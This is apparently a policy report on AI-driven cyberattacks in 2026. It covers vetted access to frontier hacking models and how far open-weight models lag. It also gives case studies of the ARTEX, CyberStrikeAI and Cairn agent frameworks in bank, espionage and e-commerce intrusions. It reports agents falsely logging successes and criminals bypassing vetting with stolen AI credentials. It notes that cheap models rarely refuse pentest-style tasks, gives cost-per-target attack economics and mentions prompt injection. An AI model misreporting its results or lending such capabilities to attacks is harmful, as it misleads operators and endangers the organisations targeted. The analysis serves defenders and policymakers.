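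This is a good way to choose whom to admit first, because a flaw in a major operating system affects far more people than one in a small company's website. It works less well for freelance testers, who can get permission to analyse an exploit but not to develop one. An individual probably can't provide the background checks and controlled devices that Anthropic requires, but the companies could let independent researchers work through a university or nonprofit that does. If Epoch AI is right that public models were already very good at finding flaws, those researchers also lost less than the publicity about Mythos Preview implied.

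### Stolen accounts and approved users

Attackers don't have to pass the vetting if they can use the account of someone who did. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes Amazon's finding that criminals stole credentials for AI models and used them to power more attacks, which gave them more credentials to steal. Using a stolen account saves a criminal money and hides who is using the model. An ordinary account still has the usual safeguards, so the theft of an account with Red Team Access would be more serious.

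Anthropic requires applicants for every tier to replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. A stolen key will then stop working within a week even if nobody notices the theft, though that still leaves enough time for an attack that takes hours.

An approved user may also misuse the model deliberately. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse. Misuse is likely because many people have access and one dishonest employee would be enough for an attack. Axios counted more than 200 companies and governments with access to Mythos Preview in June. Glasswing members have since moved to Specialized Access, which allows 25 users per organisation, so 200 members could have up to 5,000 users in total.

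Monitoring has to catch the misuse that vetting can't. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data and can withdraw access at any time. But an organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work, where misuse would be harder to investigate. Even with full records, Anthropic has to distinguish an attacker's requests from a tester's.

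### How much time a restriction buys

The public waited nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June, for a hosted model of the same class as Mythos Preview, and that model came with safeguards. An attacker who wants the same ability without safeguards or monitoring has to wait until somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model.

Safeguards on open-weight models do little to prevent misuse. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 months earlier on short hacking tasks, and from almost 7 months earlier on a simulated attack against a company network. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the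 newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index and found a similar gap.

Adding these gaps to April 2026 gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, so an open-weight developer making normal progress would need longer to match it. The last row of the table allows for this by adding Epoch AI's 7 months to AISI's latest gap.

| Basis for the estimate | Delay after April 2026 | Expected date |
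|---|---|---|
| AISI's gap for 2026 models | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's gap for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| AISI's gap for 2025 models | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Anthropic's forecast in June that many rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months | 8 to 14 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| AISI's gap for 2026 models plus Mythos Preview's lead | 11 to 14 months | March to June 2027 |

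Anthropic's forecast covers other companies' closed models as well, so open-weight ones could take longer than that row suggests.

The early dates for open-weight models to catch up look too soon. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small company network. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in one of ten attempts, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights. An open-weight model had therefore gained this ability in about four months, though unreliably. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 well below the best recent models overall. A delay of six months to a year seems a fair estimate, with some abilities arriving sooner.

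The restriction caused only part of that delay. Open-weight developers would have needed time to catch up even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The restriction added nine weeks without a public hosted version, followed by continuing limits on the most dangerous requests. GPT-5.5 was publicly available for part of those nine weeks, though it had its own safeguards and was somewhat less able to write exploits, so Anthropic's decision alone kept less from attackers than the full gap suggests.

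Whether six months is long enough depends on how quickly patches are written and installed. A severe flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to patch on average. According to the Cyentia Institute's data, the patch then takes about five months to reach the large majority of machines, so a flaw reported to its maintainer in April could be fixed on most of them by October. But on 22 May Anthropic had 827 confirmed severe flaws that it hadn't yet reported to anyone who could fix them, and part of the six months had already passed.

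Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin in November that open-weight models were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities" and that attackers who combined them with open agent frameworks were hitting organisations hard. The best closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off for the test, broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. When models improve this quickly, success rates can go from zero to 100% in six months, so restricting the newest model withholds more from attackers than the length of the gap suggests.

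## Open release, misuse and withdrawal of ARTEX in 2026

The frameworks Rubin had in mind included ARTEX, a free hacking agent that a Chinese developer posted on GitHub in the summer of 2026 and took down about ten weeks later. By then, spies and criminals were using it. The takedown ended the developer's updates, but other people kept copying the code, and researchers counted many more ARTEX installations online after the withdrawal than before.

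### Release and first misuse

The developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, previously wrote ScopeSentry, a popular Chinese program for mapping an organisation's systems and scanning them for flaws. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, the internet-scanning company Censys describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of this mapping and scanning. The agents specialise in different tasks. Each user runs ARTEX on their own server and controls it through a web page called the console. Many users leave this page open to the internet, which lets outsiders count installations.

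Sources disagree slightly about the release date. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, gives July, TechRadar gives late July, and Greig gives August. Late July is more likely, because the FBI also reports that the project gathered 1,500 to 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub within ten weeks, and ten weeks before the withdrawal was 30 July.

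The FBI says misuse of ARTEX began no later than August. Censys found that an attacker's server had been exposing ARTEX files since the middle of that month, and the file names suggested that the targets were payment and gaming services. If both dates are right, at least one attacker was using the tool within about three weeks of its release.

### The South Korean banks

The same attacker became much better known in the autumn. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches of several South Korean financial institutions to between late September and early October. By 9 October, at least nine banks had reported attacks or been named as targets in the local press, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The FBI says the attacks exposed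 the personal information of about 67,000 people.

The evidence that ARTEX was used in this campaign is far stronger than the forum posts about HexStrike AI were. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the security company published on 7 October, traces the campaign to servers where the attacker had left prompts, session histories and ARTEX configuration files in folders open to the public. TechRadar reports that the attacker took sensitive data from a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and from a mobile system for employees at another.

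The attacker's identity and motive are less clear. According to The Straits Times, CrowdStrike said the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China, but Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, says the company could not confirm that this person carried out the breaches. The FBI calls the attacks financially motivated, but Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), a summary of a BleepingComputer article, reports that the attacker's records contained no specific plan for making money.

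The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so ARTEX did only part of the work. Nobody has worked out how many of the 67,000 people would still have had their data exposed if the attacker had used only Claude Code.

### The 2,250 tenants and the three-hour intrusions

Attackers used ARTEX in a campaign against customers of the cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. The FBI's notice says that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", the separate cloud accounts of organisations further down the supply chain. That is the largest number in the notice. But the version that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November says that the compromise resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. The FBI probably corrected the wording, since a local news site would have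 little reason to change a notice it was reprinting.

The correction matters because the attackers could have got into far fewer organisations than the 2,250 tenants they tried. TechRadar reports that sign-in attempts in this campaign peaked at 2,900 a minute, enough to try each tenant once in under a minute.

According to TechRadar, the attackers gained privileged access to the cloud systems of some Microsoft customers in less than three hours. This is probably the basis for the FBI's statement that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, since the FBI notice cites the same source for both figures. If so, the three-hour figure comes from one campaign, by a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers state-backed, and doesn't show how fast ARTEX attacks normally are.

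### Other users of ARTEX

In late October CrowdStrike reported that an espionage group it calls VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX against multiple high-value targets (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). According to Sabin, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. That is about 18 a day, which would normally take a large team, but the figure counts targets, not successful break-ins.

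Amazon published its own findings on the day of the FBI's notice. It had seen several separate China-linked groups using ARTEX. One self-funding campaign stole AI credentials. Another used live deepfake video to try to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks, Greig reports. CJ Moses, Amazon's head of information security, concluded that such frameworks had moved from experiments to sustained operations that need little human involvement. Railway, a platform for software developers, and Chainstack, which provides blockchain infrastructure, also reported attacks involving ARTEX in November.

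The FBI says that ARTEX allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex attacks on many targets at once. The evidence that it helps people run such attacks is stronger than the evidence that they need little expertise. VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940 could presumably have attacked the same organisations with other tools, so ARTEX probably added more to their speed and scale than to their abilities. The attacker in South Korea is a better example of an unskilled user, because they left session records open to the public for seven weeks. But that could reflect carelessness rather than lack of skill, and some of the espionage groups in earlier cases were careless too.

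Attacks with ARTEX are also easy to notice. They produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and some attackers left the word "artex" in the data their tools sent. According to the FBI's notice, ordinary endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) blocked attempts to spread to a network's central servers. Defenders still have to act quickly, however. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group told Sabin that a thief may only need to take something valuable before anyone reacts.

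### The FBI's second notice

The FBI followed up on 5 December with a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" under a Trump administration executive order. The FBI notice treats ARTEX as one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks and describes campaigns since at least October against several sectors, including government and law enforcement. The first notice had dated misuse of ARTEX to August, so October presumably refers to a newer set of attacks. Skinner adds that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies, identify the attackers or announce any arrests.

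The FBI advises organisations to test their own networks automatically, because occasional penetration tests only measure how well they resist attackers working at human speed. Autumn-27 had described ARTEX's purpose in much the same way. The FBI doesn't recommend ARTEX, and there is little evidence of how much the tool has helped anyone's security. Many ARTEX users are researchers and red teams, but no study like the one of ARTEMIS has counted the flaws they found or how many their clients then fixed.

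### The models attackers connected

ARTEX works with almost any model, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined, with DeepSeek's Flash models used far more than any others. The FBI says attackers use these models because they are capable enough, cost relatively little, and rarely refuse work that looks like penetration testing.

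CrowdStrike found that the ARTEX installation used by the attacker in South Korea ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so headlines about "Claude agents" don't establish that a Claude model took part. Bot Mutiny notes that the model used in the attacker's remaining sessions is unknown.

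These choices limit what Anthropic and OpenAI could have achieved by restricting their strongest models. An attacker satisfied with a cheap model doesn't need to pass anyone's vetting. Cost probably matters more for an agent framework than for a person asking occasional questions, because several agents working around the clock make far more requests.

Whoever was hosting the models could still have cut off the attackers' access. CrowdStrike thinks the South Korean attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller, and the thieves Amazon described were using other people's accounts. However, a developer that sells through a reseller may see only the reseller's account, and would then need the reseller's help to find the attacker among other customers. Attackers could avoid being cut off by running an open-weight model themselves.

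### The developer's withdrawal

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, announcing on GitHub that the project "will no longer be updated and will be converted to closed source". The developer wrote that ARTEX was meant to help organisations test and improve their security, and that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent", as quoted by Cox. The developer denied any responsibility for illegal use and did not directly mention the South Korean banks.

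Greig writes that the developer "eventually" removed the project after making the statement. But the FBI dates the removal to 8 October as well, and Reuters found the page gone by the next day. Because the developer took the project down, GitHub did not have to decide whether its exploit policy applied.

The author responded to the public reports about as quickly as possible, but this was still some seven weeks after the first known misuse. By then, the code had been available to copy for ten weeks. An author who releases a tool openly usually doesn't know who is using it, so must wait for an investigator to find out and publish.

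Closing the project stopped only the developer's own future versions. An English translation by someone else appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The original had no more than about 2,000 stars after ten weeks. Others renamed the code and developed it further. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions that operators had built from 11 forks.

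The FBI lists a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, as one way attackers can still get the tool, while The Hacker News describes ARTEX-Pro as a renamed fork. These may be the same product, and it is unclear whether Autumn-27 is involved with it. Even if the seller vets its buyers, a criminal it rejects can download a free fork.

### The people who kept distributing it

In *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) describes asking several people who were still offering ARTEX on GitHub in late November why they were doing so and what they thought of requests to take it down. The title quotes one refusal. The title of Cox's longer article includes an argument for refusing, that the code is "already copied everywhere".

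That argument is correct about any one copy. If a single redistributor had deleted their version in November, an attacker would have found another within minutes. But everyone who offers a copy can use the same argument to justify keeping theirs, as with the Cybench team's case for release. If they had all removed their copies together, ARTEX would have become harder to find, though people who had saved it privately could have posted it again.

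The argument is least convincing for the English translation. On 8 October the code was not yet widely available in English, so the translator let new people read it and did more to widen access than someone who kept an identical Chinese copy online.

GitHub is unlikely to remove ARTEX, because its policy normally permits dual-use code unless attackers are using the site itself to deliver an attack, and ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server. An author can sometimes get copies removed with a copyright complaint, as Fortra did with Cobalt Strike, but open-source licences generally allow people to keep sharing code after its author stops.

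### Two counts of exposed consoles

Censys made the first widely quoted count of exposed ARTEX consoles. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), published on 5 November, reports them on 1,465 machines. About 650 of these machines belonged to two identically configured groups, which leaves about 815 separate installations. The FBI's figure of over 1,600 also comes from Censys, perhaps from a later scan.

A month later, on 4 December, The Hacker News reported that researchers had found a much larger number of exposed consoles, 8,427, of which 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. It links the count to a post by Intezer, the company where Litvak made the 2020 map of open-source attack tools. The researchers searched internet scans by another company, Validin, from 1 June to 24 November. They recognised the consoles by a small browser icon that every version of ARTEX displays, including the renamed forks.

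| What the researchers counted | Consoles |
|---|---|
| Exposed in early November, according to Censys | 1,465 |
| The same, without the two groups of identical machines | About 815 |
| First seen before the withdrawal, in Validin's data | 831 |
| First seen after the withdrawal, in Validin's data | 7,596 |
| Online during the last week of Validin's data | About 4,200 |

The totals of 1,465 and 8,427 measure different things, as do Fortra's and Spamhaus' counts of Cobalt Strike servers. Censys counted consoles online at about the same time, while the later total includes every console that appeared over almost six months. Half of those consoles stayed online for 8 days or less. The fairer comparison is between Censys' 1,465 and the 4,200 online in late November. The increase suggests rapid growth during the month, but Validin may also find consoles that Censys misses.

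Both numbers exaggerate how many people were using ARTEX. The later count is of internet addresses, so a console that moves to a new address counts twice. If it contained the same share of duplicates as Censys' count, removing them would reduce it from 8,427 to about 4,700. But neither company would see a console that a careful operator had hidden entirely from the internet.

The counts also don't separate attackers from other users. Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 machines it counted, about one in ten, also ran a tool that attackers commonly use, such as Cobalt Strike. Red teams run the same tools, so some of those machines may not belong to criminals. The rest may belong to students, researchers, or attackers who kept their other tools elsewhere.

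### Whether the withdrawal slowed ARTEX down

Taking down the project did not recall the tool. According to the counts, thousands of people set up ARTEX after its developer had stopped offering it. The Hacker News goes further and says that the withdrawal was supposed to slow ARTEX down but "the opposite happened". The counts can't support that claim, because they don't show how widely ARTEX would have spread if Autumn-27 had left the project online.

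ARTEX was already spreading quickly before the withdrawal. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, so roughly 780 of the first 831 must have appeared between 1 September and 8 October, an average of about 145 a week. After the withdrawal, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week. Whether this was a departure from the earlier trend depends on how the early growth would have continued. The average of 145 is consistent with either a steady rate or rapid acceleration. If nine consoles had appeared in the last week of August and the weekly number had then doubled every week, the total by 8 October would have been about 820, close to the actual 831.

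| Assumed growth without a withdrawal | New consoles expected in the last week of October | Compared with the actual 900 to 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at September's average | About 145 | The actual number was six to nine times higher |
| Doubling every week | About 4,600 | The actual number was more than 70% lower |

Neither assumption is realistic. Weekly doubling can't last long, and a steady rate would be odd for a new tool that had just made the news. But someone who assumed a steady rate could blame the withdrawal for a surge, while someone who assumed weekly doubling could credit it with preventing thousands of installations.

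Publicity makes the effect of the withdrawal even harder to isolate. CrowdStrike's report, the withdrawal and the English translation all came within two days, so even a daily count couldn't separate their effects. ARTEX then stayed in the news. The FBI published its first notice during a string of unrelated technology outages, and Stanton (2026) introduced the tool to Newsweek's readers in *What is ARTEX?*, noting that no evidence connected it to the outages. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's notice, somebody forked the English version about every two minutes. The withdrawal was six weeks old by then, so the news coverage is a more likely cause of the increase.

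Most of those forks probably did not lead to attacks. One fork every two minutes would be about 5,000 a week, several times the number of new consoles. Many people apparently saved a copy out of curiosity, or in case the code disappeared again, and never ran it on a public server.

The English translation also explains less of the growth than its popularity suggests. Of the consoles whose language the researchers could identify, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. If the same proportions hold for the rest, there were about 1,600 English consoles. Even if all of them appeared after the withdrawal, they would account for only about a fifth of the new consoles. Most of the growth came from Chinese versions, which people could have downloaded from the original page had it stayed up, so the withdrawal may only have changed where those users got the code.

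Measuring the effect of the withdrawal would require comparing the weekly number of new ARTEX consoles with that of a similar framework that came under the same suspicion at about the same time, but whose author left it online. The Hacker News reports counts, made by the same method, for other frameworks, and ARTEX was far ahead of all of them despite being the newest. These frameworks are poor comparisons because the company behind CyberStrikeAI also withdrew its free version, and an FBI notice devoted to ARTEX probably drew more curious people to it than to the others.

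The number of consoles is also a poor measure of harm. A better study would count confirmed intrusions with each framework before and after a withdrawal, and check whether attackers who gave up one framework moved to another. Switching would have been easy in this case. At least 70 of the machines that Censys found were running CyberStrikeAI alongside ARTEX, and others had PentAGI or HexStrike AI, so some operators already had a substitute installed.

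## CyberStrikeAI and Cairn, two more open frameworks used in attacks

Some ARTEX operators also had CyberStrikeAI installed. Its owner withdrew the free version on 26 November 2026, seven weeks after ARTEX's developer did the same. This time the owner was a security company that sold a paid edition. A third framework, Cairn, stayed public after reports that one attacker had used it to break into the websites of more than 100 companies.

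### ThreatBook's purchase and reversal

CyberStrikeAI is a penetration-testing platform that came out in late 2025. The user connects a language model, describes a target in ordinary language and receives a structured report on the weaknesses found. The project's page had a notice to use the platform only on systems the user owned or had explicit permission to test.

ThreatBook, a Chinese company that sells information about attackers and their tools, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) reports that the project had more than 6,600 stars on GitHub by then. ThreatBook claimed deployments in more than 2,300 networks, a figure that doesn't separate testers from attackers. The company promised to keep the free version available, continue investing in it, and add controls against misuse. It said it would also sell an enterprise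 edition.

Eight weeks later, ThreatBook ended the free version with immediate effect, saying that attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI. It permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites. The remaining edition is closed-source and available to "verified enterprises only".

The Hacker News reported that the project had over 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal. Those numbers come from a copy of the page archived on 10 October, so the totals in late November were probably higher. Independent forks were still available after the removal. ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of these copies, which is sensible because anyone can hide malicious code in a fork, but the warning also favours the company's own product.

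### Reports of misuse

Earlier in November, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in, much as other attackers use Cobalt Strike, and gained full control of the victims' network domains. In the week of the withdrawal, the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned about automated attacks with CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, ARTEX and similar tools. The Swiss agency added that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October, though this figure does not measure attacks.

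Another case became public a week after the withdrawal. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to an intrusion at an internet provider, in which the attackers planted webshells on three servers within 13 minutes. *Microsoft Links Linux Attack at Internet Provider to CyberStrikeAI* (Waqas, 2026) reports that they had queried subscriber records within seven minutes of their first command. The seven minutes don't include the time the attackers took to gain the access they needed to run that command.

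Investigators often publish weeks or months after an attack, so some of these intrusions may have happened before ThreatBook bought the project. For the same reason, Microsoft's case isn't evidence that the withdrawal failed. ThreatBook knew about the danger when it bought the project, since it announced the extra controls to address concerns about misuse.

### What a company owner can add

A company can look for misuse itself. ThreatBook's business already involved tracking attackers, and it says it saw them using CyberStrikeAI, while ARTEX's developer acted only after CrowdStrike published its findings. A company can also pay people to check buyers and publish advice on detecting its tool, which most individual authors can't do.

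Controls are also harder to remove from a closed product. ThreatBook's paid edition keeps a full audit trail and has permission controls for every action an agent takes.

But the paid edition runs inside the customer's network and keeps the data there, so the audit trail is mainly useful to the customer, and ThreatBook may never see evidence of misuse. The arrangement resembles Fortra's vetted sales of Cobalt Strike and carries the same risk that a buyer's copy leaks. For now, criminals have little reason to steal the paid edition because the forks are free, though that could change if ThreatBook improves it a lot.

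A company can't recall forks any more easily than an individual can, because people who copied CyberStrikeAI while it was open source generally had permission to do so.

### Commercial interest in the withdrawal

In early October ThreatBook was already running a trial of the enterprise edition in mainland China and expected to offer it across the rest of Asia-Pacific in November. It then withdrew the free version in the same month. The timing supports the suspicion that sales drove the decision, since a free version competes with a paid one.

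ThreatBook also had commercial reasons to leave the free version up. The project's large following was part of what it had just bought, and breaking an eight-week-old promise could lose it those users' trust. But a company that sells protection from hackers doesn't want to own a tool that hackers are using. The withdrawal would have looked much the same whether ThreatBook's main concern was safety, sales or its reputation. Its later conduct may be better evidence of its motive. A company worried about misuse would, for example, help defenders detect the forks and turn away suspicious buyers even when that cost it money.

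Testers without a large employer lost the most. ThreatBook's chief executive, Xue Feng, said when the company bought the project that such capabilities "should not be confined solely to cybercriminals" and other attackers. But freelance testers, like criminals, now have to rely on a fork if they don't count as verified enterprises.

### Cairn and the espionage campaign

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, calls Cairn a general problem-solving engine in *Inside Cairn* (2026). The user gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. Its agents then use a shared board to record what they have discovered and what they will try next, and the user can add hints there. Cairn becomes a hacking agent when it is given hacking tools and a company's website as the target.

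*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, is one of the most detailed accounts of Cairn's misuse. Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports that they gained access or took data at 10 of them. Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China.

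Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign and attacked all 19 organisations within two weeks. At a US teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records. The attacks used familiar methods. Unit 42 thought AI had increased their number but not their sophistication, so ordinary defences such as patching still work.

People did some of the work too. One task included login details for a company's remote-access system, and somebody must have collected those details beforehand. The attackers also ran their own fork of Cairn, with added material that the public project lacks, so deleting the public project in September would not have stopped them.

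Ten out of 19 is a high success rate, but it isn't the chance that a single operation will succeed. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). The attackers also retried some targets with a stronger model after a cheaper one had failed.

Google reported another case on 16 November. Sabin writes that hackers used Cairn during an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. This is evidence that Cairn played a part in a real break-in, but it doesn't show how large that part was.

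### One attacker's records

Some users left their Cairn control panels open to the internet, so anyone who found one could read the operator's instructions and results. Snorre identified more than 20 panels that were probably malicious. Many others seemed to belong to legitimate red teams, which suggests that testers use Cairn too. But these testers were also exposing their clients' weaknesses to strangers.

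Snorre saw no obvious government activity on the open panels and assumed that state-backed hackers would know how to secure theirs. Unit 42's findings suggest that such groups did use Cairn, so the open panels give a skewed picture of its users. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three attackers abusing Cairn for lasting access and theft.

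The busiest of them was a Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's records, identified the victims, and published *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) on 19 October. Claims Journal ran the same story the next day as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). From 25 September to the middle of October, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. Snorre estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per success.

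One hundred successes at 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours of work, more than a year of 40-hour weeks for one person. The campaign had lasted about three weeks, so an average of at least four or five attacks must have been running at once, even without counting the failures.

The number of successes is less certain than the number of attempts. The farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. The other victims did not reply, so the evidence for most of the successes is what the agents recorded. Agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen, as ARTEMIS did. If a third of the 100 reported successes were false, the cost per real success would be $75. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no sign that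 anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site contained only product support information.

### From $50 per success to $4 per target

The attacker got into about 100 of roughly 1,200 sites, or about 8%. Spread over all the targets, including the failures, the roughly $5,000 comes to a little over $4 each.

That estimate covers only the price of the AI. It leaves out the attacker's labour, such as setting up the system that fed tasks to the agents and limiting the target list to shops that had a certain amount of traffic and were confirmed to accept orders. It also leaves out servers, failed earlier attempts, and the cost of turning access into money. But the attacker may have paid less than $5,000 by using stolen access to AI models.

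The table shows how much these omissions could matter. Only the first row uses Snorre's estimate. The others are invented, and all of them assume the same 100 successes from 1,200 attempts.

| What the attacker pays for | Total | Per target | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use only | $5,000 | $4.17 | $50 |
| AI use, plus 100 hours of work at $30 an hour | $8,000 | $6.67 | $80 |
| The same work, with stolen AI access | $3,000 | $2.50 | $30 |
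| No AI, but 10 hours of skilled work on each target at $50 an hour | $600,000 | $500 | $6,000 |

An attack is profitable if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, V is what a breached site is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost per target. With one success in twelve attempts, V has to be more than twelve times c. A site worth $1,000 to the attacker is worth attacking in the first three rows, even if the real costs are several times higher than the estimate, but not in the last row.

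Many small organisations have been protected partly because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Cheap agents weaken that protection. Zorz makes a similar point about the espionage campaign, writing that the operator's hours used to limit how many targets an attacker could work on at once.

There is still little evidence that attackers have moved to smaller victims. Several of the companies Reuters named are large, and the hacker deliberately chose busy shops. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) found that newer and smaller criminal groups were trying agent frameworks, while affiliates of leading ransomware operations such as Akira and Qilin were "conspicuously absent". One possible reason is that breaking in is only part of a ransomware gang's work. If a gang already has more access than it can turn into ransoms, cheaper break-ins won't increase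 its income much.

### The response of Cairn's author

Cairn's author, known online as le1xia0, confirmed receiving Reuters' message but did not immediately answer its questions. In a post on X, the author wrote that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful use was not the intention. Snorre's description supports the first claim, since the engine can work on other kinds of problem. The author did not say in the post what they would do now that attackers were using the project.

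Cairn was still public on 12 November, when Zorz compared the attackers' fork with it. Withdrawing Cairn would also take it away from people who use it for work unrelated to security, a problem that CyberStrikeAI did not raise.

### Comparing the two outcomes

| | CyberStrikeAI | Cairn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | ThreatBook, since late September 2026 | An individual developer |
| Stated purpose | Penetration testing | General problem-solving |
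| Response to misuse | Ended the free version and kept a paid one for verified enterprises | Said that hacking was not the intention |
| Availability | Independent forks | The original project, as of 12 November |
| Misuse reported after the response | Microsoft's internet provider case | Unit 42's campaign and Google's aerospace case |

The last row can't show which response worked better. The operations Unit 42 described took place in August and September, before Reuters contacted Cairn's author, and the attack on the internet provider may have come before ThreatBook's withdrawal.

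The two projects could still provide the kind of comparison ARTEX lacked, because both came under suspicion in the same autumn and only one owner withdrew its tool. Researchers would have to allow for careless Cairn users being unusually easy to observe. The console counts that The Hacker News reported for ARTEX and other frameworks end on 24 November, so they can provide a baseline for CyberStrikeAI but don't cover the period after ThreatBook withdrew it.

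## What an agent framework adds and how it differs from earlier tools

Attackers used Metasploit and Cobalt Strike to break into networks long before anyone published ARTEX or Cairn. If agent frameworks only do the same work faster, the old arguments about release may apply to them with little change. Happe and colleagues argue that agents are a different kind of tool, while CISA describes a change in speed and scale. Anyone deciding whether to publish a framework also needs to know how much it adds to the general coding agents attackers can already use.

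### Actions, effects and users

Happe and colleagues call hacking agents indeterminate in three ways, meaning that nobody can set firm limits in advance on what they do, what they affect or who can use them.

A language model may take different steps each time it gets the same task, so the tool's developer can't list everything the tool will do. The reasons the model generates for an action may not be what led to it, so investigators may never learn why the tool did something. Users can also replace the model with a stronger one after release.

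An agent's effects are open-ended because it pursues a general goal with a broad set of tools, whereas an exploit usually targets one flaw. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to do penetration tests. An agent may also harm people its operator never meant to attack. For example, it could treat hidden text on a website as an instruction to attack another site, which is known as prompt injection.

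Testers used to need years of training, and they learned the profession's ethics along the way. Agents let people skip both. Happe and colleagues call this a "capability-ethics gap". Someone without that training may also fail to notice when an agent is wrong or about to cause damage.

Happe and colleagues concede that each of these properties has a precedent.

| Earlier tool | What was hard to limit | What still limited it |
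|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks | What they would discover | Users needed substantial infrastructure, and the output was only a list of findings |
| Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, when run in a power plant | Its effect on fragile control equipment | Few people could get into the plant, and testers had agreed rules |
| Metasploit | Who could use it | A known set of exploits, and an operator who picked the target |

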